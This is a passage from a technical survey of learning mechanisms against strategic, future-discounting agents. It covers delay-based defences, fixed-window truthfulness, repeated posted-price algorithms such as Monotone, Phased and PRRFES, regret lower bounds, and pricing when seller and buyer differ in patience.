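Haghtalab and colleagues apply their method to four kinds of game and obtain the following upper bounds on regret, assuming the designer knows γ. The bounds as listed omit further logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Type of error | Regret against a discounted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Security games with n targets | Jumps at boundaries | n(log T + T_γ) |
| Demand learning, buyer's value varies | Pointwise | √T + T_γ |
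| Strategic classification with d features | Pointwise | T_γ^(1/4) × √d × T^(3/4) |
| Finite games with about m designer actions | Jumps at boundaries | T_γ(√m/V + T_γ m³) |

In demand learning, where a seller posts prices without knowing how demand responds to them, the agents' patience adds little to the regret in a long game. With a million rounds and T_γ = 100, the patience term is a tenth of √T = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. In strategic classification, the designer runs D parallel copies of the algorithm, each for T/D rounds. Their total regret scales as D × (T/D)^(3/4) = D^(1/4) × T^(3/4), which explains the factor T_γ^(1/4). At T_γ = 100, this factor roughly triples the regret.

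The bound for finite games is the weakest. V is the volume of a ball that fits inside the region where the agent gives the response the designer wants. This volume shrinks very quickly as m grows, so the guarantee is useful in practice only when the designer has few actions to choose from.

Researchers have also used the reduction for agents who learn rather than plan. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) traces its use from auctions to general games, and then to agents who forget old data fairly quickly.

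### Agents with hidden types

*Learning to Lead* applies the same comparison of present loss with delayed gain to an agent who knows more than the designer and can mislead it through both reports and actions. In each round the agent draws a private type, which affects both sides' rewards. The designer announces a lottery over its own actions for each type the agent might report. The agent reports a type, sees which action the lottery selects, and then takes a hidden action. The designer sees only the reported type and its own reward.

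An agent may sacrifice current reward, through its report or its hidden action, to influence later rounds. If rewards lie between −B and B, two outcomes can differ by at most 2B in a round. So when the rules for the next ℓ rounds don't depend on the current round, neither kind of sacrifice can exceed 2Bγ^ℓ/(1−γ), where γ is the agent's discount factor. The designer can create this delay by repeating the current mechanism or by switching to a dummy mechanism that uses the same lottery for every report.

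The designer then uses the reports as choices from a menu of a few lotteries. Each choice reveals which lottery is closest to the agent's preferences, and a binary search over such menus narrows down the preferences of all the types. The designer never learns which preferences belong to which type label, and doesn't need to, since the labels only name rows of the menu.

After this search, the designer again steps back from the boundary by considering only mechanisms in which every type prefers its own lottery to the others by a small margin. If the margin exceeds what the agent would sacrifice, the agent reports truthfully. For large enough T, the regret is at most a constant times √T × (log T)³, but the constant grows exponentially with the dimension of the problem.

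The type reports may matter even when the agent has no foresight. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) study a related game in which the agent best-responds in every round and the designer does not know what the possible types want. They prove that no-regret learning is impossible if the designer sees only the agent's actions. If the designer also learns the agent's true type after each round, regret of about √T is possible.

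### When the designer does not know γ

The formula for the delay requires γ, which a designer can rarely observe. An upper bound on γ is enough, because a delay long enough for a patient agent is also long enough for a less patient one. Guessing too high makes the delay longer than necessary, but the guarantee no longer holds if the guess is below the true γ.

Haghtalab and colleagues avoid the guess by trying many delays at once. In their security algorithm, one copy of the learner runs in the odd rounds, a second in rounds 2, 6, 10, …, and a third in rounds 4, 12, 20, …. Copy r waits 2^r rounds between its tests, so about log₂ T copies cover every useful delay. Each copy keeps a range of answers consistent with the responses it has seen. An agent may fool the copies that wait only a short time between tests, but not those that wait a long time.

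When the designer needs to act, it discards copies, starting with the shortest delay, until the ranges of the rest overlap, and then plays a point in the overlap. That point always lies within the range of the first copy whose delay is long enough, so it cannot be far wrong, even though the designer never finds out which copy that is. In security games, this method multiplies the T_γ term in the bound by log T, and Haghtalab and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid this factor. In demand learning with varying values, the bound stays at √T + T_γ, up to logarithmic factors.

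*Learning to Lead* uses a single delay that grows with the length of the game. If the designer updates the mechanism n times in the main stage, the delay is ln n, rounded up and then squared. For any fixed γ below 1, γ raised to this delay eventually becomes smaller than any fixed power of 1/n, so the designer doesn't need to know γ.

The paper's schedule may make the delay long enough only in very long games. For ε = 0.01, the delay first reaches the 66 rounds needed for γ = 0.9 in a game of about 776,000 rounds, and the 917 rounds needed for γ = 0.99 in a game of about 10^16 rounds. The theorem relies on sacrifices much smaller than 0.01, so it needs even longer games. A designer with even a rough upper limit on γ would do better to use the formula.

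### Where delay stops working

As γ approaches 1, the required delay grows without limit. In a game of 10,000 rounds with γ = 0.999, holding the sacrifice to 0.01 takes a delay of 11,508 rounds, which is longer than the game, so the designer would never use a report. Delay also fails against a full-horizon agent, who loses nothing by waiting for the reward. A moving-window agent who looks fewer than D rounds ahead is the easiest to handle because it sees no delayed effect and has no reason to misreport.

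Li and Lin prove that every learning algorithm has regret at least proportional to T_γ on some persuasion problem, and proportional to T once γ reaches 1 − 1/T. They first build a one-round problem, similar to selling to a buyer with an unknown value, in which no menu of schemes does nearly as well as knowing the receiver's belief. They then show that any learner with regret far below T_γ would yield a menu that does. Their algorithm, which needs γ to set its delay, has regret of order T_γ × log² T. One logarithm comes from the number of steps in its binary search, and the other from the wait after each step.

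These lower bounds describe the worst case. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) studies the average case and finds that in most games an uninformed leader can learn effectively against a fully informed strategic follower.

Even where delay works, it slows learning. Suppose a designer compares K options in rotation and discards the bad ones. Once the reports already made are enough to discard an option, it stays in use until the designer can use those reports. If m options remain, it takes up about D/m extra rounds during the delay. Summed over all the options, this wastes at most about D(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) rounds. With ten options, that is about 193 rounds for D = 66 and 2,686 for D = 917.

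Waiting that many rounds is easy for an advertising exchange but impractical for a buyer of yearly contracts. If suppliers discount only because of interest, with γ about 0.95 per contract, the buyer would have to wait 149 years to hold their sacrifice to 0.01. Delay is practical when rounds are frequent and agents discount much faster than the interest rate.

Delay also blocks only the effects that pass through the designer's decisions. If a seller has limited stock, a refusal leaves one more unit to sell, which changes later rounds even if the seller has not looked at the refusal. A limited budget, as in Dai and colleagues' model, has the same effect. Haghtalab and colleagues leave limited inventories as an open problem and ask whether other information screens, such as random delays or the kind of noise added to protect privacy, could do better than a fixed wait.

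## Fixed-window agents and rules frozen within the window

Delaying every report by a fixed number of rounds is a defence that has drawbacks, and some agents don't require it. If the rules stay frozen until the window ends, a fixed-window agent's reports can change the rules only for rounds that it ignores.

### Truthful reporting in every round

If truthful reporting is a dominant strategy in the stage mechanism, as in a posted price or a second-price auction, and if, until the window ends, an agent's reports during the window cannot affect the rule it faces, its later values, its budget or its right to take part, then truthful reporting in every round is an equilibrium among fixed-window agents.

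This holds because, when the others report truthfully, an agent's report affects only its payoff in the current round. Its payoff over the window is the sum of its payoffs in the separate rounds, each of which depends on the rule, the agent's value and all the agents' reports in that round. Its past reports cannot have changed the rule or its value, and the others report truthfully whatever it has done. The agent therefore can do no better than maximise its payoff in each round separately, which truthful reporting does. The argument also works from the middle of the window, even after someone has lied.

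One-round agents also tell the truth in such a mechanism, so the designer sees the same behaviour from both types of agent. Discounting inside the window makes no difference, because multiplying a round's payoff by a positive weight doesn't change which report is best in that round.

*Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) describes a similar pattern in markets. Players who take prices as fixed typically have no reason to misreport, but most market mechanisms lose this property once players consider their own effect on prices. A fixed-window agent is right to take a frozen rule as given.

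The published case is Theorem 2 of Dai and colleagues, whose planner fixes a shadow price for each window. In each round, the planner multiplies this price by each agent's publicly known resource cost to get a charge, then subtracts the charge from the agent's report. The agent with the highest remainder wins if that remainder is positive. It pays its own charge plus the second-highest remainder, or only its own charge if no other remainder is positive. Suppose agent A has a value of 0.8 and a charge of 0.3, and agent B has a value of 0.7 and a charge of 0.1. If both report their values, the remainders are 0.5 and 0.6, so B wins and pays 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. To win, A would have to report more than 0.9, and would then pay 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 for something worth 0.8 to it.

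Dai and colleagues first prove that truthful reporting is dominant under this rule in a single round, then extend the result to the window by the argument above. The charges may vary from round to round with the costs, since only the shadow price has to stay fixed. In their model, values are drawn independently in each round, but the argument also holds if values persist or drift, as long as winning or losing doesn't change them.

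### Other equilibria in the same window

Truthful reporting is an equilibrium over the window, but it is no longer a dominant strategy, because rivals can react to what an agent did earlier. Consider two second-price auctions in one window, with two bidders who know each other's values. One values each item at 0.8 and the other at 0.6. If both bid truthfully, the stronger bidder wins both items, pays 1.2 in total and earns 0.4.

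The bidders can also take turns. The stronger bidder bids 0 in the first auction, the weaker one wins it for nothing, and they swap roles in the second. If the stronger bidder wins the first auction, the weaker one bids 1 in the second and the stronger one bids 0. The stronger bidder earns 0.8 by taking turns and 0.2 by breaking the arrangement, so it complies. Turn-taking is also an equilibrium, and the seller earns nothing from it.

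A designer can score a mechanism by its best equilibrium or by its worst. Novikov calls the worst-case score guaranteed efficiency. The truthfulness result does not show that the worst equilibrium is good. The full mechanism of Dai and colleagues helps here because the planner occasionally offers a randomly chosen agent a random price and sells if the agent's report is at least that high. If such an offer can come in any round, truth is strictly better than any other report. Both bidders are then truthful in the last round whatever happened before, so the turn-taking unravels backward from that round.

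### Ten rounds at one price

The effect of the window is easier to see with a single buyer, who has no rivals to react to. A seller offers one unit per round for two windows of ten rounds each, to a buyer who values every unit at 0.8. The price is 0.6 throughout the first window. If the buyer refuses any unit in that window, the price drops to 0.3 for the second window. Otherwise it stays at 0.6.

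A refusal costs the buyer 0.2 at once and saves 0.3 in each round of the second window. One-round and fixed-window buyers count only the loss, so they never refuse. A full-horizon buyer refuses once, in any round of the first window, and earns 9 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.5 = 6.8 instead of 4. A second refusal would not lower the price further. The seller's revenue falls from 12 to 8.4.

A discounted buyer who refuses will do so in round 10. The price cut arrives on the same date whichever round the buyer chooses, so it pays to postpone the loss. In round 10, refusing is better than accepting if

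0.3(γ + γ² + … + γ^10) > 0.2,

which holds once γ is just above 0.4. A buyer with γ = 0.5 values the price cut at 0.30 in round 10 but only 0.15 in round 9, so it would refuse in the last round and in no other.

The freeze limits this buyer to one lie per window but doesn't prevent it. A γ of 0.4 corresponds to an effective horizon of less than two rounds, so even a very impatient buyer manipulates the price at the boundary. Lengthening the window hardly helps, because its last round still comes right before the next window.

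### A price that reacts inside the window

Under a modified rule, the price drops to 0.3 in the round after a refusal, stays there until the window ends, and then returns to 0.6. A fixed-window buyer that refuses in round 1 earns 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 over the window, compared with 2 from accepting throughout. It refuses as early as possible because it loses 0.3 for each round it waits. The seller's revenue per window falls from 6 to 2.7.

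The buyers behave as follows in the first window under the two rules.

| Buyer | Cut applies from the next window | Cut applies from the next round |
|---|---|---|
| One-round | Never refuses | Never refuses |
| Fixed-window | Never refuses | Refuses in round 1 |
| Moving-window, looking one round ahead | Refuses in round 10 | Refuses in round 1 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Refuses in round 10 | Refuses in round 1 |
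| Full-horizon | Refuses once, in any round | Refuses in round 1 |

A short delay before the price drops doesn't restore truthfulness if the drop still falls within the window. If a refusal in round 1 lowered the price only in round 10, the fixed-window buyer would still give up 0.2 to save 0.3. A longer delay leaves fewer rounds at the lower price, but the buyer gives full weight to each one within the window.

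### Budgets, quotas and unfinished jobs

An agent's reports can also affect its own later opportunities, even if the designer never changes the rule. Suppose a bidder in a series of second-price auctions may win only one item per window. Two rounds remain, the bidder values an item at 0.8 in either round, and the highest rival bid in the last round is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. Entering the last round with the quota unused is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. Winning now gives up that 0.4, so the bidder's best bid is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, whereas a bidder with a one-round window would bid 0.8.

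A designer would be wrong to treat the bid of 0.4 as the bidder's value, but the low bid need not do harm. It saves the quota for a round that may have less competition. Agents can also bid below their value when winning changes what they want. A user of a shared computing cluster with one job to run has no use for the machine once the job is finished, so each bid has to reflect the chance of running the job later at a lower price.

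One-round agents aren't necessarily the easiest to deal with when opportunities carry over from one round to the next. Zhang and Conitzer study environments in which the designer's actions change the state the agent faces next. In their experiments on synthetic environments, a one-round agent could considerably hurt a designer whose mechanism ignored incentives, even when the two had exactly the same preferences. A likely reason is that the agent, unlike the designer, doesn't count later rounds, so it steers the designer towards actions that look good now but leave both worse off later.

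### The planner's budget

In the model of Dai and colleagues, the planner also has a limited budget, and the full algorithm cancels any allocation that would exceed it. This step depends on history because earlier allocations determine how much of the budget is left. Theorem 2 covers only the allocation and payment rule, not the cancellations, and its proof relies on that rule depending only on current reports, current costs and the frozen shadow price.

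In the complete mechanism, an agent can have a reason to lie even if it ignores every later window. Suppose two rounds remain in the window, each allocation uses one unit of budget, and one unit is left. A single agent faces a charge of 0.6. Its value is 0.7 now and will be either 0.7 or 1 in the next round, with equal probability. If it reports truthfully, it earns 0.1 now and nothing in the next round. If it reports less than 0.6, it saves the last unit for the next round, where it expects to earn 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25.

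A later proof in the appendix, about agents who look beyond the window, deals with the budget. Dai and colleagues define a stopping round, the first one after which a further allocation might break a constraint. The planner cancels nothing up to and including that round. They conclude that the full game has an equilibrium that matches the separate window equilibria until then. But if the agent in the example is truthful, the current round is the stopping round, and the agent would rather lie in it. The proof doesn't cover agents who change their reports to make the budget last longer.

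This gap probably matters little when the shadow price is well set, because the budget then almost never runs out early, as Dai and colleagues argue informally. It matters more in small systems with tight budgets, where one agent's purchases can make the budget run out noticeably sooner.

### A stage mechanism that is not truthful

Freezing a rule preserves the behaviour it produces in a single round, including any lying. Suppose a seller has two identical units and charges every winner the highest losing bid. Agent A values a first unit at 0.8 and a second at 0.5, and agent B wants only one, which it values at 0.6. If both are truthful, each wins one unit and the price is 0.5, which is A's own losing bid for a second unit. If A claims that a second unit is worth nothing, the price falls to 0 and A's payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.8.

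A one-round agent would tell this lie, and a fixed-window agent would tell it in every round. The two still behave alike, but neither is truthful, so Dai and colleagues use a different payment when agents can want several units. Each winner pays the value that the others lose because it takes part, plus any resource charge. With no resource charge, B pays 0.5 because it deprives A of a second unit, and A pays nothing because B has no use for another one. A then earns 0.8 by telling the truth.

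### Windows that do not line up

The truthfulness result also requires that no rule change fall inside an agent's window. In the ten-round example where the cut waits for the next window, suppose the buyer's own window runs from round 4 to round 13. In round 10 the buyer still counts rounds 11 to 13, which belong to the seller's next window. A refusal saves it 0.9 over those three rounds, so it refuses. An overlap of one round would be enough, since one round at the lower price saves 0.3.

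A seller who can't avoid an overlap can limit how far the price moves at each change. With three rounds of overlap, a cut of less than 0.067 would not tempt this buyer to refuse, but it would still tempt a buyer whose value is barely above 0.6, because that buyer loses almost nothing by refusing.

If the designer's and agents' windows start together, they line up when the designer's window is a whole number of agent windows. For example, a designer can safely change prices every quarter when agents have monthly goals. Monthly changes are not safe with agents who have quarterly goals, because two of every three changes fall inside a quarter. When participants' financial years end in different months, there may be no date for changing prices that suits them all.

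A moving-window agent's window never stays aligned with the designer's for long. *Robust Repeated Auctions under Heterogeneous Buyer Behavior* (Agrawal, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2018) calls such agents k-lookahead buyers, where k is the number of later rounds they take into account, and *Dynamic First Price Auctions Robust to Heterogeneous Buyers* (2019) uses the same term. When k is smaller than the designer's window, the buyer looks beyond the end of the window in its last k rounds. With k = 3 and ten-round windows, this happens in 30% of rounds.

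Agrawal and colleagues also define a broader class of forward-looking buyers, whose lookahead may change from round to round but is always at least one. A fixed-window buyer fails this definition only in the last round of its window, when its lookahead is zero. Even a buyer with a lookahead of one refuses in that round, so a guarantee for one class does not automatically apply to the other.

### Descriptions of people and steps in proofs

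The fixed-window model describes people whose pay depends on quarterly results, or who leave when a campaign ends. A fixed-window agent can also represent a series of employees who each stay for one window, as long as each handover happens when the rules change.

Distrust can have the same effect as a short horizon. Agrawal and colleagues report that buyers of display advertising often don't trust the seller to implement the announced mechanism. A buyer who trusts a price list only until it expires may care a lot about next quarter, but has no reason to give up anything now for a discount promised after that date. This buyer acts like a fixed-window agent whose window automatically matches the seller's.

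Goals can undermine the result even when they create exactly the right window. The proof assumes that an agent's total payoff is the sum of separate payoffs from each round. But a manager who earns a bonus for buying 100 advertising slots by the end of the quarter also cares about the total number bought. With one round left and 99 slots bought, the last slot is worth its ordinary value plus the bonus, so a truthful report of the ordinary value would be too low. The model therefore fits someone paid by the unit better than someone with a target.

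Dai and colleagues use fixed-window agents only as an "intermediate device" in a proof, so they don't need to assume that real agents stop caring when a window ends. An earlier version of their paper, *Incentive-Aware Dynamic Resource Allocation under Long-Term Cost Constraints* (2025), splits the welfare lost to misreporting into a part that arises within windows and a part that arises from attempts to influence later ones. The truthfulness result shows that the first part is zero, so only the second needs to be controlled. An agent who discounts the future is seriously tempted to influence later windows only near the end of the current one.

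## Repeated pricing for a single buyer

Discounting first appeared in the theory of learning mechanisms in work on a market with one seller and one buyer. Many auctions on advertising exchanges attract a single bidder, so no second bid sets the price and the seller's revenue depends entirely on the reserve. The reserve then works like a posted price, which the buyer accepts or rejects. Kleinberg and Leighton showed in 2003 how quickly a seller can learn to price when each round has a new buyer, who has no reason to lie. But on an exchange the same advertiser may return thousands of times a day. Amin and colleagues therefore studied a buyer who returns every round, and found that the seller can learn profitably only if this buyer discounts the future.

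In Amin and colleagues' model, the seller commits to a pricing algorithm, offers one unit per round for T rounds, and does not discount future revenue. They gave one algorithm, Monotone, for a buyer whose value v never changes, and another, Phased, for a buyer who draws a new value each round from a fixed distribution.

### Monotone: a price that only falls

Under Monotone, the seller starts with a price of 1, the highest value the buyer could have. The seller multiplies the price by a factor β slightly below 1 after each refusal and leaves it unchanged after each acceptance.

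Once the buyer starts buying, it never refuses again. If a further price cut were worth a lost sale, the buyer would have done better to give up an earlier sale, when the price was higher and the sale earned less. The buyer therefore has only a starting round to choose. In a long game, buying from now on at price p is worth (v − p)/(1−γ), and refusing once more before buying is worth γ(v − βp)/(1−γ). Buying now is at least as good when

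p ≤ v / (1 + γ(1−β)/(1−γ)).

While the price is above this threshold, the buyer gains more from the next price cut than from buying now, even if the price is already below v. Once the price falls below the threshold, the buyer gains more from each purchase and the cuts have become smaller, so waiting is no longer worthwhile.

Amin and colleagues suggest β = √T/(1 + √T), which the seller can set without knowing γ. For T = 10,000 this is 100/101, so each refusal lowers the price by about 1%. With γ = 0.9 and v = 0.8, the threshold is 0.7345, so the buyer refuses 32 times and then buys at 0.727 from round 33 on. An honest buyer would have started buying in round 24, at 0.795. By refusing nine more times, the buyer saves about 0.07 on each of nearly 10,000 units. The seller earns 7,250 out of a possible 8,000, so its strategic regret is 750, compared with 64 against an honest buyer.

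The published guarantee is much looser. It limits the regret to

√T × (4vT_γ + 2v ln(1/v)) + v,

which here is 100 × (32 + 0.36) + 0.8, or about 3,240. Amin and colleagues simplified a longer formula to get this bound, and the longer formula gives 817. For a fixed γ, the guaranteed loss grows like √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

The seller loses far more to a more patient buyer. At γ = 0.99, with the same β, the buyer holds out until the price reaches 0.40, and the seller loses about half of the 8,000. The simplified guarantee is then useless because it is above 32,000, more than the entire 8,000. The guarantee is informative only when T_γ is well below √T.

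### Phased: exploring, then exploiting

When the buyer's value varies, the seller learns little from one acceptance and has to estimate how often the buyer accepts each price. Under Phased, the seller chooses from a finite list of prices and works in phases of 2, 4, 8, … rounds. Each phase begins with exploring rounds, in which the seller offers every price on the list equally often. In the exploiting rounds that follow, the seller offers only the price that earned the most during exploration. The seller carries no estimates over to the next phase.

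The buyer's choices in an exploiting round don't affect later prices, so the buyer is honest there. A lie during exploration can lower the price for the rest of the phase. A parameter α between 0 and 1 controls how much the seller explores. In a phase of n rounds, the seller tries each price n^α times, or for an equal share of the phase if that is smaller. More trials give the seller better estimates and mean the buyer must refuse more sales to distort them.

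Suppose the list contains only 0.3 and 0.6, α is 1/2, and the buyer values every unit at 0.8. In a phase of 64 rounds, the seller tries each price eight times, then charges the price that earned more for the remaining 48 rounds. If the buyer accepts everything, the seller settles on 0.6. If the buyer refuses 0.6 five times out of eight, the trials at 0.6 earn less than the trials at 0.3, and the seller settles on 0.3. The five refusals cost the buyer 1.0 but save the buyer 14.4 over the remaining rounds. The seller's revenue for the phase falls from 36 to 18.6.

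A fixed-window buyer tells this lie if its window covers the whole phase, because it then counts both the cost and the saving. If one window ends with the sixteenth and last exploring round and another covers the exploitation, the buyer counts only the cost and tells the truth throughout. The seller fixes the exploration prices in advance, so the rule is frozen during those rounds, in the sense of the previous section. Freezing the rule for the whole phase would give the same protection, but the seller could not use what it learned until the next phase.

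A buyer whose window has a constant length, say 20 rounds, can manipulate early phases but not late ones. In a phase of about a million rounds, the seller tries each price 1,024 times, and the buyer would have to refuse the price of 0.6 at least 513 times to change the outcome, which is more refusals than fit in a 20-round window.

The same thing happens with discounting. Suppose the seller tests 0.6 last and keeps it in case of a tie. In the 64-round phase, a buyer with γ = 0.9 who refuses the last five offers gives up 0.82 and gains 1.76, both discounted to the first refusal. In a 256-round phase, the buyer would need nine refusals, giving up 1.23 to gain 1.16, so it tells the truth. A full-horizon buyer lies in every phase because the number of refusals needed grows like the square root of the phase length, while the saving grows in proportion to the length.

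Amin and colleagues prove that the regret of Phased grows like T^α + T_γ^(1/α), ignoring logarithmic factors. A larger α means more exploration, which raises the first term and lowers the second. The proof requires demand to change gradually with price, because otherwise the buyer could mislead the seller at almost no cost.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

Amin and colleagues proved their lower bound of T_γ/12 by turning any repeated pricing algorithm into a rule for a single sale:

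1. The seller asks the buyer to state a value b.
2. The seller works out how a buyer with value b would play the whole repeated game against the algorithm.
3. The seller picks one round of that game at random, choosing round t with probability γ^(t−1)/T_γ, and applies that round's price and decision to the single sale.

The buyer's expected gain from stating b is the total discounted gain from playing the repeated game as a buyer with value b would, divided by T_γ. The buyer maximises that total by playing according to their true value, so they state it truthfully. Their expected gain from doing so is never negative, because a buyer in the repeated game can always refuse every offer.

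Amin and colleagues then show that for every such single-sale rule, there is a value at which the seller's expected revenue falls short of the buyer's value by at least 1/10. This is because prices high enough to capture most of a high value are too high for a buyer with a low one. Multiplying by T_γ gives a loss of at least T_γ/10 in the repeated game, measured with the buyer's discount weights. The seller weights all rounds equally, which can only increase the loss. The final theorem states the slightly weaker bound of T_γ/12.

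The true constant is larger. In a single sale, a seller can limit its worst-case loss to 1/e, about 0.37, but no lower. It does this by drawing the price at random between 1/e and 1, with probability density 1/p at price p. A buyer with value v above 1/e pays v − 1/e on average. The reduction turns this into a lower bound of about 0.37 T_γ.

For a buyer with γ = 0.9, the bound is under 4 units regardless of the game's length. For a full-horizon buyer, T_γ equals T, and the seller loses a fixed share of the possible revenue at the worst-case buyer value. The seller cannot do better than drawing one price from this distribution at the start and keeping it for all T rounds.

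### Making refusals expensive

The gap between Monotone's √T and the lower bound of T_γ is wide. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, showed that Monotone's weakness comes from never raising the price. Small steps take a long time to bring the price down to the buyer's value, while large steps may drop it well below that value, where it stays. Every algorithm that never raises the price has regret of at least about √T/4 at some value, even against an honest buyer.

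A seller who knows γ can improve Monotone by making the steps smaller for patient buyers. With β = 1 − 1/√(T × T_γ), the loss in the example falls from 750 to about 300. Mohri and Muñoz Medina prove that no sequence of falling prices whose steps shrink over time can guarantee a much smaller loss.

A buyer can easily fool a faster search. In a binary search, refusing the opening price of 0.5 once keeps every later price below 0.5. Mohri and Muñoz Medina start from a fast search that Kleinberg and Leighton designed for honest buyers, and add a penalty for refusing. The price climbs from 0 in steps of 1/2. After each refusal, the search returns to the last accepted price and squares the step, so the steps shrink to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. A buyer with v = 0.8 accepts 0.5, refuses 1, accepts 0.75, refuses 1 again, and then refuses 0.8125. In 10,000 rounds, the search needs at most five refusals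 to find the value to within 1/10,000.

In the penalised version, the seller offers a refused price for r rounds in total before moving on. A buyer who wants a lower price must therefore give up r sales, and the reward arrives r rounds later. Haghtalab and colleagues' method has a similar delay, but here the seller waits only after a refusal, and the search produces very few refusals.

The regret is of order T_γ × log T × log log T. The seller has to know an upper bound on γ to choose r. In simulations where neither algorithm was given γ, Mohri and Muñoz Medina set r to log T, and their algorithm still did far better than Monotone.

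### Letting the price come back up

In the penalised search, a successful lie lowers the price permanently, because the seller never again exceeds a price the buyer has refused. The penalty must therefore grow with the length of the game. This is also a problem for a seller who does not know how long the game will last. For such sellers, Drutsa (2017) proves in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* that if the price can fall twice below its opening level and refusals put a lasting cap on it, the regret is proportional to T for some buyer value, however heavily the buyer discounts. A buyer whose value is barely above the opening price earns almost nothing by accepting it, and can get a much lower price for the rest of the game by refusing a few times.

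PRRFES, an algorithm from another paper by Drutsa, avoids this by removing the cap. It also raises the price in shrinking steps and repeats a refused price r times. It then offers the last accepted price for a fixed number of rounds, during which the buyer's decisions do not affect later prices. After those rounds, it raises the price from there in smaller steps and may go past the refused price. Lying now gets the buyer only a temporary discount, so r depends on γ alone.

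One suitable choice is r = ln(2/(1−γ))/ln(1/γ), rounded up, which is 29 for γ = 0.9 and 528 for γ = 0.99. With this r, the buyer refuses a price only if its value is less than the price plus one step. For a fixed γ, the regret grows like log log T. Kleinberg and Leighton had proved that no seller who posts prices can beat this rate, even against an honest buyer.

The table applies the published guarantees to a buyer with γ = 0.9 and v = 0.8, using the longer formula for Monotone and the best r for the penalised search.

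| Algorithm | Maximum regret, 10,000 rounds | Maximum regret, 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 817 | 8,890 |
| Penalised search | 340 | 610 |
| PRRFES | 156 | 172 |
| Revenue if the seller knew v | 8,000 | 800,000 |

The regret guarantee is still weak when the buyer is patient. At γ = 0.99, PRRFES guarantees regret of at most about 2,440 over 10,000 rounds. Its regret is of order T_γ × log T_γ × log log T, while the method of Haghtalab and colleagues gives log T + T_γ × log T_γ, which is better against very patient buyers.

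Drutsa shows that PRRFES also works for some buyers who do not discount geometrically, provided that the ratio of each round's weight to the previous one never rises. It can fail if the buyer becomes more patient over time. With weights of 1/(t(t+1)), a penalty that starts in round 10 must last more than 100 rounds for all the rounds after it to be worth less in total than the current sale. The required length grows with the square of the round number, so no fixed penalty length r is always enough.

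### An algorithm that relies on patience

Customers may be confused when a seller lowers a price and later raises it again. Drutsa therefore designed a version of PRRFES in which the price never falls. The seller starts at 0 and raises the price after each acceptance. Eventually a patient buyer refuses a price below its value, because accepting would lead to a price above its value. After the penalty rounds, the seller offers the refused price for a while, and the buyer accepts it.

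The guarantee covers only buyers with γ above about 0.618. The algorithm fails against a buyer who considers only the current round, because that buyer accepts every price up to its value. Once the price exceeds that value, it never comes back down, so the seller makes no further sales. Most defences against manipulation work better on less patient buyers, but this one needs the buyer to think ahead.

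### Menus instead of single prices

With posted prices, the seller learns that a price is too high only by losing a sale. Zuo reduces this loss by offering two options in each round, a whole unit or a slightly smaller amount at a lower price. The smaller amount can be a share of a divisible good, a lower level of service, or a chance of receiving the item.

Suppose the seller knows that the buyer's value v lies between 0.75 and 1, an interval of width δ = 0.25. The seller offers a fraction 1 − δ of a unit, here three quarters, for 0.5625, or a whole unit for 0.78125. A buyer who considers only this round is indifferent between the two when v = 0.875, the midpoint of the interval. If v = 0.8, the buyer gains 0.0375 from the smaller amount and 0.01875 from the whole unit, so it chooses the smaller amount. The seller learns that the value is below 0.875 and still earns 0.5625, whereas it would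 have earned nothing if it had posted a single price and the buyer had refused.

The seller discourages lies by keeping the same menu long enough that everything afterwards is worth little to the buyer by comparison. The seller must wait longer as the interval narrows, but each round costs less because the seller holds back a smaller fraction of the unit. The total regret is of order T_γ and does not depend on T. Zuo extends the lower bound to menus, so this rate is the best possible for a buyer with a fixed value and geometric discounting.

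### When seller and buyer differ in patience

Regret compares algorithms by their worst case. A seller who knows the distribution of buyers' values may prefer to maximise average revenue, and the best algorithm then depends on whether the seller or the buyer is more patient. Vanunts and Drutsa derive the best algorithm for each case in a model where both sides discount.

If the two sides discount equally, no algorithm beats a constant price. Under any algorithm, a buyer with a higher value gets at least as many discounted units. Suppose buyers take an extra unit once their value passes 0.6. A buyer with a value of exactly 0.6 is indifferent about that unit, so the seller must be charging 0.6 for it. The extra unit therefore brings in the same revenue as a posted price of 0.6. The algorithm's revenue is an average of revenues from posted prices, so it can't exceed the best of them. *Is Learning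 Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* calls this the No Learning Theorem and traces similar results back at least to Baron and Besanko's work on regulated firms.

If the buyer is more patient than the seller, the seller should ask for all the money at the start. Vanunts and Drutsa call this the "big deal". The buyer pays one large price in the first round and gets every later unit free. A buyer who refuses faces later prices too high to be worth paying. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rounds never end, and the discount factors are 0.9 for the buyer and 0.8 for the seller. The best constant price is 0.5, which earns the seller 1.25 on average. The big deal costs the buyer 5 and attracts the same half of buyers, so it earns the seller 2.5 on average. It works only if the buyer trusts the seller to keep delivering.

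Dynamic pricing is worthwhile when the buyer is less patient than the seller. The best prices usually have no simple formula, so Vanunts and Drutsa find them numerically. The prices below are optimal for two rounds, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and discount factors of 0.8 for the seller and 0.2 for the buyer.

| Offer | Price |
|---|---|
| First round | 0.518 |
| Second round, after a refusal | 0.336 |
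| Second round, after an acceptance | 0.563 |

Buyers with values above 0.563 buy both units, and those with values between 0.336 and 0.563 wait for the cheaper second unit. The seller earns 0.484 on average, compared with 0.45 from a constant price of 0.5. Buyers with values between 0.518 and 0.563 misrepresent their values by refusing a first price they could profitably pay. The seller does best to tolerate this, because preventing all misrepresentation would reduce revenue more than these refusals do.

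With three rounds, the best algorithm can set a third price higher than one the buyer has already refused. This happens when the seller's discount factor is 0.8, the buyer's is above about 0.54, and the buyer refuses the first price but accepts the second.

Unequal patience can also produce absurd results if the model allows loans. As Zuo points out, a patient seller could pay an impatient buyer $1 in the first round and ask for repayment in the last. With γ = 0.9 and 100 rounds, the buyer would agree to repay almost $34,000. Zuo rules this out by letting the buyer walk away at any time.

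### Changing values and rival buyers

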